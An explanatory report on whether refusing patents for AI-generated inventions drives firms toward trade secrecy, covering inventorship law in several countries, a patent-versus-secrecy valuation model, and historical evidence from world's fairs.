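# Whether denying patents for AI-generated inventions pushes automated R&amp;D into secrecy

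## Patents, trade secrets and the argument that exclusion breeds secrecy

Most patent systems recognise only humans as inventors. If an AI system produces an invention that no person conceived, the company that runs the system cannot patent it. Some economists, lawyers and AI researchers expect companies to keep these inventions secret instead. AI systems now do a growing share of research and development (R&D), including research on AI itself, so the worry is that the public and regulators will know less about what automated R&D can do.

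The human-inventor rule requires every patent to name a natural person who conceived the invention. The rule could push research into secrecy because a firm that cannot patent an invention can often still hold it as a trade secret.

### What a patent gives and what it costs

A U.S. patent lets its holder stop others from making, using, selling or importing an invention in the United States, under the U.S. Code's section on the *Contents and term of patent*. If the invention is a process, the holder can also stop others from selling products made by it. The right starts when the patent office issues the patent and ends 20 years after the filing date, with some extra time if the office was slow. It applies even to a rival who came up with the same invention independently.

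In return, the applicant must publish a technical description of the invention, known as the patent disclosure. Oppenheimer (2024) explains in *The Artificial Intelligence Solution to the Patent Obviousness Problem* that a US applicant must describe the invention and how to make and use it in "full, clear, concise, and exact terms", so that a person skilled in the field could do the same. Article 83 of the European Patent Convention imposes a similar duty, and *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) cites patents as an example of how disclosure and ownership can coexist. Examiners enforce the requirement. Oppenheimer counts about 3.15 million rejections of patent claims (the numbered statements that define what a patent covers) at the US office in the year to February 2024. In 24% of them, the examiner found that the description would not have enabled a skilled reader to reproduce the invention.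 Only obviousness was a more common ground, at 39%.

In 1933, the US Supreme Court described a patent as what inventors receive in exchange for disclosing a discovery they could otherwise keep secret and profit from indefinitely. Before a reform that took effect in November 2000, the patent office kept US applications confidential until it granted a patent, so an inventor who failed to get one still had the secret. Under the U.S. Code's section on the *Confidential status of applications* (2011), the office now normally publishes an application promptly after 18 months from the earliest filing date. Oppenheimer complains that most applicants therefore give up the secret before they know whether they will get a patent.

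A firm that used AI to make an invention may be unsure whether its engineers contributed enough to count as inventors. If the patent office refuses the application after publishing it, the firm has disclosed its invention without getting a patent. The human-inventor rule could therefore deter some applications that would have succeeded, in addition to those it formally excludes.

### What a trade secret protects

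A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is not generally known and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, gives these conditions in its guide to trade secrets and notes that recipes, source code, manufacturing methods and even records of failed experiments can meet them. A competitor with such records could avoid repeating the failures. The holder does not have to register the information or pay a filing fee. Information can remain a trade secret when employees and suppliers know it under confidentiality agreements, or when two firms discover it independently and each keep it secret.

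Trade secret protection lasts as long as the secret does. The formula for Coca-Cola is the standard example, and a patent on it would have expired generations ago. But the protection is much narrower than a patent's. It applies against people who get the information by improper means. Title 18 of the U.S. Code lists theft, bribery, espionage and breach of a duty of secrecy among these, and expressly excludes reverse engineering and independent derivation. According to IPPT's *Trade Secrets*, European Union law also allows people to discover the information independently or by taking apart a product they lawfully hold.

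WIPO's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a company with a cheaper manufacturing process. The company limits who knows the process, restricts access to it and signs confidentiality agreements with its partners. If a competitor bribes an employee for the details, the company can sue. If the competitor buys the product and works out the process from it, or develops the same process independently, the company has no claim. The competitor may then publish the process, which ends the secret, and a competitor that developed it independently may even be able to patent it.

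Secrecy suits some inventions far better than others. A firm can use a process invention inside its own factory or data centre for years without outsiders seeing it, but anyone who examines a self-disclosing invention can work it out from the product once it is on sale.

Trade secret law has no equivalent of the human-inventor rule. The federal definition in Title 18 depends on the information's value and the measures taken to protect it, and the owner is the person or entity with rightful title to it. IPWatchdog's *Protecting AI-Generated Inventions as Trade Secrets Requires Protecting the Generative AI*, a 2022 article on a patent news site, compares an AI system to a widget-making machine whose owner also owns the widgets. Kimel reads the law the same way but notes that no court had yet tested whether the output of an AI system qualifies.

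The IPWatchdog article warns, however, that if a rival can lawfully copy or reconstruct the AI system, the rival may be able to generate the same invention. The information might then count as "readily ascertainable" and lose its trade secret protection. The article therefore advises keeping at least part of the AI system secret too. A firm that did this would hide its research tools along with its results, which would conceal more than keeping any one invention secret. The same reasoning suggests that some of these secrets will be short-lived, because rivals with comparable AI systems may reach the same result by themselves.

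### AI-generated inventions, AI-assisted inventions and patents on AI

Of the several topics discussed under AI and patents, the human-inventor rule affects only AI-generated inventions, in which the inventive idea came from an AI system and no human conceived it. The best-known claimed examples are a food container and a flashing light. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler sought patents for them in many countries, naming an AI system called DABUS as the inventor, and courts and patent offices have mostly refused the applications.

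An AI-assisted invention is one that a human conceived while using AI as a tool. Halicin, an antibiotic compound that a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology identified with a machine-learning model, is a reasonable example. The researchers chose the problem, trained the model and tested its predictions in the laboratory. The human-inventor rule does not exclude an invention merely because AI helped, as long as a person conceived it.

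Patents on AI technology itself, such as a new method of training a neural network, raise no question about inventorship if an engineer devised the method. *Global AI Patent Grants Top 100,000 for First Time* (Esfandiari, 2026) takes its figure for these patents from the annual count by IFI CLAIMS, a patent data company. A firm could keep adding to that count while keeping secret everything its AI systems invent, so the figure is not evidence that the human-inventor rule does little harm.

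AI-generated and AI-assisted inventions are harder to tell apart in practice than in these examples. *AI-Generated Inventions*, a guide for US applicants by the law firm Fox Rothschild, treats this distinction as the core question and tells inventors to keep detailed records of what the humans contributed. Where human conception is hard to establish, the firm suggests considering trade secret protection.

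### The argument in five premises

The case against the human-inventor rule, in the form that matters for AI oversight, is a chain:

1. The human-inventor rule removes a meaningful set of inventions from patenting.
2. The owners of those inventions choose secrecy over publication or open use.
3. Their secrecy costs society knowledge that it would otherwise have had.
4. The lost knowledge includes evidence of gains in AI capability.
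5. Losing that evidence weakens oversight of dangerous research automation, such as AI systems that develop more capable AI systems with little human control.

Each premise can fail while the others hold. The first fails if firms can nearly always name an employee who did enough to count as the inventor. The second is partly causal, and is weakened if firms would have kept the same inventions secret anyway. This may be true of software. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a law review article reposted in 2026, describes trade secrecy as already the default protection for algorithms and source code, in part because patents and copyright protect them poorly. If that is right, firms might disclose rather few AI-generated algorithms even if they could patent them.

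The third premise depends on how long the secrets last and on whether anyone would have learned from the patents. The fourth is open to question because the duty of disclosure covers the invention and how to make and use it, but not how anyone came up with it. A patent on an AI-generated drug could adequately describe the molecule and its synthesis without revealing what sort of AI system proposed it. The fifth may not hold because a regulator with the power to inspect a company's research in confidence might not need the patent record.

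The full conclusion requires all five premises, so moderate doubts about each add up quickly. If each premise has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is about 33%. The first three alone support a more modest conclusion, that the human-inventor rule slows the spread of technical knowledge. This economic complaint could be correct even if patents revealed nothing useful about AI capability.

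### Who makes the argument

The economic part of the argument, that owners without access to patents will increasingly opt for secrecy, was already in circulation when IPWatchdog published an article on it in 2022. The article agrees that they probably will, but says concern about the consequences may be overstated. It gives three reasons, all drawn from *Kewanee Oil v. Bicron*, a 1974 Supreme Court decision on trade secrets. Trade secret law itself rewards invention, holders of secrets share them under contract with firms that can develop them, and when a secret invention goes into public use, competitors learn that a solution exists and may look harder for it.

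These replies have some force against the claim that innovation will suffer, but they are much weaker against the concern that inventions will be hidden. A contract partner bound to silence doesn't inform regulators or the public, and competitors learn from an invention only when they can see it at work. They often can't see it when it is a process running on someone else's servers.

The most prominent recent statement of this argument comes from Google DeepMind researchers. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, September 2026) describes how markets and institutions might coordinate "AI scientists", its term for systems that generate hypotheses, plan experiments and carry out research with minimal human supervision. In a short passage on intellectual property, the researchers note that discoveries made without substantial human intervention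 could be unpatentable and fall straight into the public domain. They welcome what that would do for open science, but they also think that refusing patents may increase opacity, since well-funded companies that cannot secure exclusive rights may turn to trade secrets.

An unpatentable invention can become public or stay secret. Without a patent, others are free to use the invention once they know about it, but denying the patent does not disclose it to them. Whether they learn about it depends on what the owner chooses to do and how easily outsiders can work it out.

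Tomašev and colleagues raise a separate problem that is easily confused with secrecy. AI is making hypotheses very cheap to generate, but testing them remains expensive; they cite an estimate of $2.6 billion for bringing a new drug to market. Without some period of exclusivity, they argue, companies may decline to pay for the tests. The economists Gaétan de Rassenfosse and Adam Jaffe and the legal scholar Melissa Wasserman have likewise found that the case for patents on AI-generated inventions is stronger for commercialising them than for producing them. Ending secrecy would not solve this problem, because a promising molecule is still a loss if its structure is published but nobody takes it through clinical trials.

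The DeepMind passage conjectures that companies "may" pivot to secrecy. The works it cites for this date from 2011 and 2018, before AI systems could run a research project from end to end, and offer no data on what owners of AI-generated inventions have done. The passage also doesn't connect patents with the monitoring of AI capability, so it supports the first three premises at most. One of its suggested remedies is a digital token for trade secrets. A laboratory that bought the token would automatically be bound by a nondisclosure and commercialisation agreement. This might help an unpatented discovery reach a laboratory willing to test it, but the public would know no more about the discovery.

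## Which inventions the human-inventor rule excludes

The secrecy argument depends on the human-inventor rule keeping a meaningful set of inventions out of the patent system. None of the major patent offices accepts an AI system as an inventor. They agree much less on how much a person must do to count as an inventor, and an applicant who names an employee as the inventor will seldom have to prove what the employee did.

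### The rule in the main patent systems

Since 2011, the US Patent Act has defined an inventor as the "individual" who invented or discovered the subject matter. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the Federal Circuit, the US appeals court for patent cases, read "individual" in its ordinary sense of a human being. The court noted that the Act also uses "himself" and "herself" for this individual and requires each inventor to swear to a belief about who made the invention. Thaler argued that patents on AI-generated inventions would encourage disclosure. The court rejected his policy arguments as speculative and without basis in the statute or the record, and did not examine whether patents would have that effect. It also left open the status of inventions that humans make with AI assistance. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2023 (Managing IP, *SCOTUS rejects plea to review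 DABUS decision*). The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes that the Supreme Court has since declined to hear Thaler's parallel copyright case.

In *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023), the UK Supreme Court reached the same result and dealt more fully with ownership. Thaler claimed the patents because he owned the machine, by analogy with the doctrine of accession, under which the owner of a cow also owns its calf. The justices rejected the analogy because the doctrine covers tangible property, and an invention is intangible. Under the UK Patents Act, anyone other than the inventor must claim the right to a patent through the inventor, so the machine's owner has no claim if there is no inventor. The justices said they were interpreting the Act, not deciding whether inventions by autonomous machines should be patentable.

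In Japan, Thaler made the secrecy argument to the Intellectual Property High Court (2025), which answered that this was a matter for the legislature. The court also quoted a passage from a 2016 government report on the opposite danger, that the owners of AI systems could monopolise a vast amount of information because the systems produce so much of it. The ruling became final when Japan's Supreme Court dismissed Thaler's appeal on 4 March 2026, according to SOFTIC, a Japanese software law centre.

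Since 1 January 2026, China's patent examination guidelines have required applicants to give true identity information for every inventor and barred them from naming an AI system as one, according to the translation in China IP Law Update's *China's National Intellectual Property Administration Releases Revised Guidelines for Patent Examination* (2025). The law firm DLA Piper (2025) explains that only a "civil subject" can hold an inventor's rights under Chinese civil law, and an AI system is not a civil subject.

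Applicants in the European Union usually apply to a national office or to the European Patent Office (EPO), which is not an EU body and also covers countries such as the UK. In *J 0008/20 (Designation of inventor/DABUS)* (2021), an EPO board of appeal held that a machine is not an inventor under the European Patent Convention. The board also refused Thaler's fallback request, which identified no person as the inventor, according to the EPO's *Press Communiqué of 6 July 2022 on decision J 8/20* (2022).

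South Africa is the exception. It issued a patent naming DABUS as the inventor in July 2021, but it does not formally examine applications, according to Managing IP's *DABUS*. Mukwevho and Oriakhogba (2024), in *Situating liability for patent infringement by Artificial Intelligence Systems in South Africa*, described South Africa as still the only country to have granted such a patent. An article on the news site TechCentral argues that the patent office should have rejected the application. Future applications may face substantive examination, which a new Patents Bill is expected to phase in for some technical fields, according to Chambers and Partners' *Patent Litigation 2026* (2026). The government was still revising the bill in March 2026, as Barnard (2026) reported in *Upcoming Patents Bill and Design Amendment Bill to Bring Significant Changes*.

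A South African patent is of little use to a firm that sells elsewhere. The patent offices of the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and Europe receive about 85% of the world's applications, according to PYMNTS's *Patent Offices Race to Define Who Owns Agentic AI Inventions* (2026), and all five have refused to accept an AI as an inventor.

### Conception

Under US law, the inventor is whoever conceived the invention. The US patent office's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (November 2025) sets out this test.

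For a patent claim to pass the test, somebody must have had in mind a "definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention", which means a particular solution rather than a general goal or a research plan. That person must have known every feature the claim requires, clearly enough that someone of ordinary skill could make the invention without extensive research or experimentation. The person must also be able to describe the invention in detail, because otherwise nobody could later confirm that they had the whole of it in mind.

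If a patent claims a battery whose electrolyte contains two named salts in a stated proportion, the chemist who thought of the salts and the proportion conceived the invention, even if a technician mixed them. A manager who only set the goal of a battery that charges in five minutes did not conceive it. Nor does a person conceive it merely by owning the laboratory, paying for the work, or switching on an AI system that then suggests the salts and the proportion.

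People can get help with an invention and still be its inventor. The USPTO cites an 1853 Supreme Court decision that Samuel Morse was the inventor of the telegraph even though he had sought information and advice from the best sources available. The agency puts AI systems in the same category as laboratory equipment and research databases. An AI system may even "generate ideas", as long as the human conceived the claimed invention.

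That proviso does not settle the hardest case, in which an AI system outputs a complete invention and an engineer reads it. She then knows every limitation of the claim, but it is unclear whether the idea has formed in her mind, as the test requires, or whether she has only learned it. Under the USPTO's February 2024 guidance, a person who merely recognised an AI system's output as an invention was not necessarily an inventor, but the office has withdrawn that document entirely. The closest provision in the new guidance concerns plant patents, for which an inventor must have contributed to creating the plant as well as appreciated that it was unique. If a court applied the same principle to molecules or software, reading the output would not be enough to make her an inventor.

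The 2024 guidance also used a test of whether a human made a *significant contribution* to the invention, which courts had designed for disputes among several human inventors. The USPTO now says that this test does not apply when only one person worked with the AI, because an AI system cannot be a joint inventor. Taken literally, this makes the standard harder to meet. Someone who thought of half the claimed features while the AI supplied the rest made a significant contribution, but conceived the complete invention only if the AI's half counts as help from a tool.

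Patent attorneys, however, expect the change to make patents easier to get in practice. Rich and Borella (2025) call it a "point of emphasis" because the case law is the same but the new director wants examiners to be more flexible and readier to grant. Courts do not have to follow the patent office's guidance, so a patent that a lenient examiner grants could still be held invalid years later, when its owner tries to enforce it.

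### The lower threshold in Germany

German law also requires a human inventor, but the human's contribution can be much smaller. In *DABUS* (2024), the German Federal Court of Justice, the country's highest civil court, held that a machine cannot be an inventor. But according to the official summary in WIPO's *Contribution of Germany to a Document updating Sections V and VI*, a person qualifies as the inventor if their contribution substantially influenced the overall success. The law firm Boehmert & Boehmert (2024) says that programming the system, training it on data, starting the search or selecting from the results might qualify. The contribution itself does not need to be inventive, and another firm, Finnegan, notes that a person can be the inventor even if the AI made the main contribution.

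The court therefore allowed Thaler to name himself as the inventor, with a note that he had induced DABUS to generate the invention. His German patent attorney, Malte Köllner, told JUVE Patent that there is always some human influence and that the kind does not matter. He contrasted this with the United States, where the authorities require a person to contribute creatively.

### Four inventions under the test

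Suppose a chemist asks an AI agent for molecules that block a certain protein. The agent proposes 200, and she picks one that looks easy to synthesise. She had only a goal until the agent gave her the structure, and choosing among finished candidates may not be the same as forming the idea of one, so it is uncertain whether she could patent the molecule in the US. Her case would be much stronger if she had replaced part of the molecule to make it dissolve more easily and then claimed the altered version. She could also claim a dosage form or a treatment method that she devised herself, although a rival might then be free to sell the same molecule in another form. In Germany, her selection could be enough for a patent on the molecule.

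Whether a chip layout has a human inventor can depend on how the claim is worded. Engineers give an AI system a list of circuit blocks with limits on heat and wire length, and the system returns a position for each block. No person thought of those positions, so a claim that recites them will probably fail. But if an engineer had already decided to put the memory around the edge of the processor to shorten the wires, she can claim that arrangement, and the system only worked out the details. If the engineers noticed the arrangement only when they saw the system's output, their case is the same as the chemist's. One chip could therefore contain both an AI-assisted invention and an AI-generated one.

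The third case most closely resembles automated research on AI. A researcher tells a group of AI agents to reduce the computing power needed to train a model and leaves them running overnight. The agents propose changes, run experiments and keep what works. By morning they have written up a training method that nobody at the company had thought of. The researcher only set a goal, and if she repeats the experiment the next day, she is only testing an idea that already exists. Unlike the chemist, she did not choose among candidates. Of the four examples, this is the clearest AI-generated invention under US law.

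In Germany, starting the search might make the researcher the inventor. The company could then name her in a German application and rely on its filing date in the United States. The USPTO requires the two applications to have at least one human inventor in common, so she would still have to meet the US conception test. The USPTO would not accept the filing date of a foreign application that named only an AI system.

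The ordinary patent requirements also apply to a training method. China's new guidelines give the example of a patent application for counting ships in images with a deep-learning model. The examiner finds it not inventive because an earlier document described the same steps for counting fruit on a tree, and the applicant had not changed how the model was built or trained. A method that improved the training would be more likely to qualify.

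Finally, suppose an AI system finds a way to multiply two very large numbers in fewer steps. No human conceived the method, so it fails on inventorship. But it would also fail if a mathematician had worked it out by hand, because patent law also restricts subject matter. Japan's Patent Act covers only "technical ideas utilizing the laws of nature". China requires a technical solution to a technical problem. The European Patent Convention excludes mathematical methods as such. US courts exclude abstract ideas, and the Supreme Court's 2014 *Alice* decision made that exclusion harder for software applicants to avoid. A narrower claim, such as one to a circuit that multiplies numbers in the new way, might qualify, and then it would matter again who conceived it.

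Bare algorithms would be unpatentable even without the human-inventor rule, so a firm's decision to keep one secret is not evidence for the first premise. This matters for automated AI research because much of its output is algorithms.

### Naming a person and leaving out the AI

An applicant can avoid most of these difficulties by naming an employee as the inventor and not mentioning the AI system. The EPO's board said it knew of no case law that would stop the user or owner of a device from designating himself as the inventor. The patent firm Mathys & Squire (2022) thought this might be a hint to do so. The UK Supreme Court also said that Thaler's case might have ended differently if he had called himself the inventor and DABUS his tool, as Jewson notes in *Supreme Court finds that AI machines cannot be 'inventors'*.

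Thaler lost because he insisted that he was not the inventor, and the authorities accepted his claim. The UK office could not question his account, the USPTO did not challenge it, and nobody disputed it in Japan. None of these cases established that DABUS had invented anything by itself. An applicant who conceals an AI system's role benefits from the same trust. The USPTO presumes that the people named in an application are the real inventors. Chinese guidelines forbid naming false inventors, but examiners generally do not check without evidence of one.

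Examiners who looked for AI inventorship would find little evidence of it, because an application need not explain how anyone arrived at the invention. AI-written prose isn't evidence either, because lawyers also use AI to write up human inventions. Law360's *Tech In-House Attys Say AI Rivals Humans At Writing Patents* reports that current and former in-house lawyers from Google and Meta said at a conference that experienced attorneys often rate AI-drafted applications above human-drafted ones in blind tests. An examiner might become suspicious if one employee appeared as the inventor on hundreds of unrelated applications in a year, or if the company had publicly claimed that its AI made the discovery.

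A rival can investigate how an invention was made more easily once the patent owner sues. In a US infringement case, the defendant can demand internal documents and question the named inventor under oath. Research agents often leave detailed logs, which could show that the claimed molecule appeared in the agent's output before any employee mentioned it. US law lets a patent owner correct an honest mistake in the list of inventors, but if no human belongs on the list, the patent is invalid. If the inventor's sworn declaration was knowingly false, a court could also refuse to enforce the patent.

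Japanese law gives the defendant a similar defence, and the patent office can refuse an application that names a false inventor. But the Intellectual Property High Court conceded that there may be nobody with standing to bring a separate invalidation case on this ground, because only the person entitled to the patent can bring one, and an AI-generated invention has no such person. A rival might therefore have to wait for the owner to sue before challenging the patent on this ground.

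Most patents are never litigated, so the risk falls mainly on valuable ones. A drug company with a billion-dollar product has good reason to worry about its laboratory records, much more than a firm that files hundreds of minor patents to deter competitors. Atamewan (2026) argues in *Valuing What the Machine Helped Build* that buyers and investors should price uncertainty about who invented something as a separate risk.

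Nobody knows how often applicants leave out an AI system that did the inventing, because a successful omission leaves no trace in the patent record. Thaler told the Japanese court that the rule could increase false naming, and the judges accepted that existing law had not anticipated the problem, but their judgment contains no figures. The incentive to omit the AI is strong, and the chance of detection is low. Many cases would not involve deliberate fraud. The chemist who picked one molecule out of 200 may sincerely regard it as her invention, and the law is unclear enough that she could be right.

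If this practice is common, the rule pushes fewer inventions into secrecy than its critics suppose, but it obscures how much research is automated. The patent makes the molecule and its synthesis public, so other researchers can build on them, but it doesn't reveal that an AI system came up with the molecule. Anyone using patents to track automated research would credit a human chemist. The US rule also encourages this omission, because a rival accused of infringement could use a candid account of the AI's role to argue that the patent is invalid. The German court's approach removes much of that pressure, since Thaler could put DABUS's part on the record and still be the inventor.

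### How large the excluded set is

The rule is certain to exclude an invention only if no person conceived it and the owner admits this or a rival can prove it. Few inventions seem to meet these conditions today. The leading refusals all concern one applicant, who volunteered that no person had conceived the inventions.

In a larger group of inventions, a person did something but perhaps not enough to count as an inventor. Firms can probably get patents on many of these, though a court might later invalidate them. Some firms will choose not to file because they could disclose the secret and then lose the patent. So the first premise holds only weakly for drugs or machinery, where people usually choose, alter and test what an AI system proposes. It is more plausible for research that runs entirely on computers, such as the overnight search for a training method.

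The rule would exclude more inventions as AI systems became more autonomous. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, distinguishes assistants that work under close human direction, agents that carry out multi-step computational research, laboratories that choose and run their own experiments, and "AI Scientists" that go from hypothesis to revised theory. Each increase in autonomy leaves people fewer chances to conceive part of the result. A firm with ten inventions a year could respond by having a scientist refine each discovery before it files, but this would be impractical for ten thousand.

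Court rulings could change the number of excluded inventions just as much. If a US court held that recognising an AI system's output is not conception, the overnight training method would be unpatentable and many drug patents would be open to challenge. If it followed the German court instead, the rule would exclude almost nothing, because that court found some human preparation or influence behind every invention that current AI systems can make.

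## How firms choose between patenting, secrecy and publication

A firm that cannot patent an invention can keep it secret, publish it, or put it on sale and try to stay ahead of imitators. The argument's second premise is that the human-inventor rule makes firms choose secrecy. This is true of an invention only if the firm can hide it and would have patented it if the law had allowed.

### An illustrative model

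A simple model shows which inventions meet both conditions. Its figures are made up, and only the comparisons between them matter.

Suppose an invention earns its owner a yearly profit π as long as nobody else can use it. A patent protects that profit for T years, but only in part, because rivals can read the patent disclosure and design around it, which means reaching the same result by a method the patent does not cover. The owner keeps a share s of the profit. Money that arrives later is worth less, so the model discounts it at a yearly rate r. Getting the patent costs c. The patent is then worth:

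sπ(1 − e^(−rT))/r − c

A secret never expires, but in any year it may get out through a leak, reverse engineering or a rival's independent discovery. If λ is the yearly chance of this, and the profit stops when it happens, secrecy is worth:

π/(r + λ)

The chance of losing the secret has the same effect as a higher discount rate. λ is an annual rate rather than a probability, so it can be 1 or more. The average secret lasts 1/λ years, which is 20 years at λ = 0.05 and one year at λ = 1.

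This example uses π = $10 million, r = 0.1, s = 0.7, c = $0.5 million and T = 17. T is 17 because a patent's 20 years run from the filing date and examination might take three years. The patent is worth about $56.7 million however easy the invention is to copy, but the value of secrecy depends heavily on how easy copying is.

| Yearly chance of losing the secret (λ) | Average life of the secret | Value of secrecy | Value of the patent | Effect of making the invention unpatentable |
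|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 years | $66.7m | $56.7m | None, because the firm keeps it secret either way |
| 0.1 | 10 years | $50.0m | $56.7m | The firm switches from a patent to secrecy |
| 1 | 1 year | $9.1m | $56.7m | The invention is soon visible and unprotected, or the firm never develops it |

The two options are equal near λ = 0.076, when the average secret lasts about 13 years.

An AI-generated training method that runs only in its owner's data centre probably belongs near the top of the table. The firm would have kept it secret anyway, so the human-inventor rule doesn't add any secrecy. A drug molecule belongs at the bottom, because a competitor can buy the drug and analyse it, so the rule can't push the firm into secrecy. But the rule may stop the drug from reaching patients. If the molecule still needs $20 million of testing, an owner who expects to earn $9.1 million from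 it will drop it. Tomašev and colleagues raise this validation problem.

The second premise describes only the middle row. An example might be a manufacturing process that leaves faint traces in the product, so a determined rival would need about ten years to work it out. The owner loses $6.7 million by switching to secrecy, and everyone else loses the patent disclosure. If bringing the process into use cost another $20 million, the firm would still go ahead in secret if λ was below 0.4. The middle group would then cover secrets with an average life of 2.5 to 13 years.

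The size of this group depends heavily on how well patents work. If rivals could not design around the patent at all (s = 1), it would be worth $81.2 million, and a secret would have to last 43 years on average to match it. If the owner kept only 40% of the profit, the patent would be worth $32.2 million, and a secret lasting less than five years on average would match it.

Filing costs also matter when inventions are small. For an improvement worth $100,000 a year, a patent would be worth only about $72,000 after costs, while not disclosing it would be worth $91,000, even if rivals copied it after a year on average. A firm whose AI systems produce thousands of minor improvements would therefore leave most of them unpatented under any inventorship rule.

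### Using patents and secrets together

In the model, firms choose one form of protection, but many firms use both patents and secrecy for the same product. A chemical company might patent a catalyst and keep secret the temperatures at which it works best. *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000) cites earlier research on chemical firms that split inventions this way.

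It is usually hard to tell whether a firm that uses both patents and secrecy has combined them on one invention or used them for different inventions. *Protecting Innovation Through Patents and Trade Secrets*, a study of German firms, avoids this problem by examining firms that completed only one innovation project in three years. Of these firms, 45.0% used patents, and about six in seven of those patent users also used secrecy. Overall, 38.8% used both methods, about 6% used patents without secrecy, about 24% used secrecy without patents, and the rest used neither.

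Most of these firms already keep part of an invention secret, so without a patent they would be hiding only the rest, and the public would lose less than a full account of it. A firm could also patent the features its engineers conceived and keep the AI-generated ones secret. The published patent would then give a misleading picture of where the important work was done.

### The risk that a rival patents the same invention

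The model leaves out the risk that a rival will independently make the same invention, patent it, and sue the firm that invented it first and kept it secret.

*Blocking the Sword of Damocles* (Perritt, 2025) illustrates a risk of secrecy with a fictional professor who has a secret method for stopping AI systems from making factual errors. A lawyer writes to order him to stop using it because someone else has patented an almost identical method. Everyone in the field had been working on the same two promising approaches, and the rival arrived at the method without stealing anything.

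If the professor had used his method publicly, it would have counted as prior art, the existing public knowledge that examiners use to judge whether an invention is new. His secret use generally does not count, because the public could not learn the method from it. US law also now favours the first inventor to file, so he could not invalidate the patent by proving that he had the idea earlier.

A firm that keeps an invention secret may still have a defence if a rival later patents it. Section 273 of the US Patent Act lets a firm keep using an invention that it was using commercially at least a year before the rival's filing date. Internal use can qualify, which matters for a process that never leaves a factory or data centre. But the defence covers only what the firm was actually using, not every variation, so if an AI system revises a process every week, the latest version might not be covered.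 A laboratory that has the invention but hasn't yet used it commercially can't rely on the defence.

Some companies exploit this weakness. Dean Farmer, a patent lawyer, told the trade news site Fierce Biotech that an investment fund he once worked for watched competitors for signals and began filing early patents based on them, without knowing the exact chemistry. Levine and Sichelman (2018), in *Why Do Startups Use Trade Secrets?*, list fear of someone else's patent among the reasons for startups to avoid secrecy.

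The human-inventor rule reduces this danger. If the rival's version also came from an AI system, with no human who conceived it, the rival cannot validly patent it either. The rival may still compete with the first firm, but it cannot use a patent on that version to shut down the first firm's process.

Denying the patent also makes secrecy safer, because a rival who makes the same discovery can't patent it either. In the middle row, where the yearly risk λ is 0.1, secrecy is worth $50 million. Suppose 0.04 of that risk comes from a rival who would make the same discovery and patent it. If the rival can only use the discovery in secret, the first firm might keep earning $4 million a year after the rival's discovery, until one of the other risks ends the secret. Secrecy is then worth $55 million, only slightly less than the patent would have been.

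This protection is incomplete. A rival can patent the invention if one of its scientists also conceived it, and may well get a patent by falsely naming an employee as the inventor. Germany's low threshold makes a valid patent easier to get there, so a firm with a German factory has more reason to worry than one that operates only in the United States.

Choosing secrecy is also hard to undo. In the US appeals court case *Metallizing Engineering v. Kenyon Bearing*, Judge Learned Hand wrote that an inventor who exploits a discovery commercially "must content himself with either secrecy, or legal monopoly". The inventor now has a year from the start of commercial exploitation to file, and after that loses the right to a patent even if the public has learned nothing. In *Helsinn*, the Supreme Court confirmed that a sale can have this effect even when the buyer must keep the invention confidential.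 If Congress relaxed the human-inventor rule, a firm that had already profited from a secret AI-generated process for several years would therefore probably be too late to patent it.

### Reasons to publish

Defensive publication is another way to deal with the risk of a rival's patent. Once a firm publishes an invention, nobody can patent it, and the firm can go on using it, but so can everyone else. Firms sometimes reveal only part of what they know. The German study describes a theoretical model in which an innovator keeps its invention secret but discloses enough to stop a second inventor from patenting it.

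The human-inventor rule weakens the motive for defensive publication. A firm gains little from publishing first if it expects rivals to reach the same result with AI but not to get a patent on it. The rule could therefore reduce defensive publications as well as patent disclosures. Firms that worry about rivals falsely naming an employee as the inventor would still have a reason to publish, and defensive publication is cheap.

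Firms also publish for reasons unrelated to patents. An AI company might publish a discovery to show customers what its system can do, or to attract researchers who want their work to be known. A firm may disclose some of its knowledge so that others build products that work with its own, a practice that management researchers call selective revealing. In another model that the German study reviews, a firm leading a race discloses its progress to persuade a competitor to give up.

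In the illustrative model, a firm publishes when the benefit of publishing exceeds the value of the secret. Publicity worth $10 million would justify publishing an invention that rivals will copy within about a year, since that secret is worth only $9.1 million, but it would fall far short of the value of a secret that could last 20 years. The inventions that firms publish voluntarily are therefore likely to be those that would have come out soon anyway or that earn little.

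Publishing can also let a competitor get ahead when a product takes years to develop. Fierce Biotech describes a 2019 paper by the Stanford researcher Irv Weissman on a promising target for cancer drugs. Pheast Therapeutics, a company founded on his work, began its first human trial in April 2025. Antengene, based in Shanghai, had taken a drug aimed at the same target into trials in 2023. The timing doesn't prove that Antengene relied on the paper, but an investor quoted in the article treats the case as a warning about openness.

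### Evidence from the world's fairs

Patent records cannot show how often inventors choose secrecy, because they contain only patented inventions. The economist Petra Moser instead used the catalogues of nineteenth-century world's fairs, where exhibitors showed both patented and unpatented innovations.

*Why Don't Inventors Patent?* (Moser, 2007) begins with a model much like the one above. An inventor compares the share of profit that a patent would preserve with the share that secrecy would, and files if the difference is worth more than the cost of patenting. The share that secrecy preserves varies widely between industries because some products are much easier to copy than others.

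The inventions in her examples varied widely in how hard they were to copy. Isaac Singer needed 11 days to reverse-engineer a competitor's sewing machine in 1850. Dyers in the Indus Valley had been making a bright madder red since about 2600 BC, but European dyers could not copy it for a very long time. The process took 30 secret steps, including treating the yarn with rancid oil and sheep dung.

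Moser's figures fit the model. At the Crystal Palace exhibition in London in 1851, only 11% of British innovations and 15% of American ones had patents. The British rate was 5% in chemicals and 30% in manufacturing machinery, while the American rate was zero in chemicals and 40% in machinery. Inventors patented their better innovations more often, but in the same industries as the rest. *Innovation without Patents* (Moser 2012), a later version with more than 8,000 innovations, finds that differences between British and American patent law had little effect on these decisions.

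The 89% of British exhibits without patents were not all secrets. Some exhibitors may have relied on a head start, and others may have had nothing patentable. A manufacturer was also unlikely to exhibit a process he wanted to hide. The comparison between industries is better evidence for the model than the overall rate.

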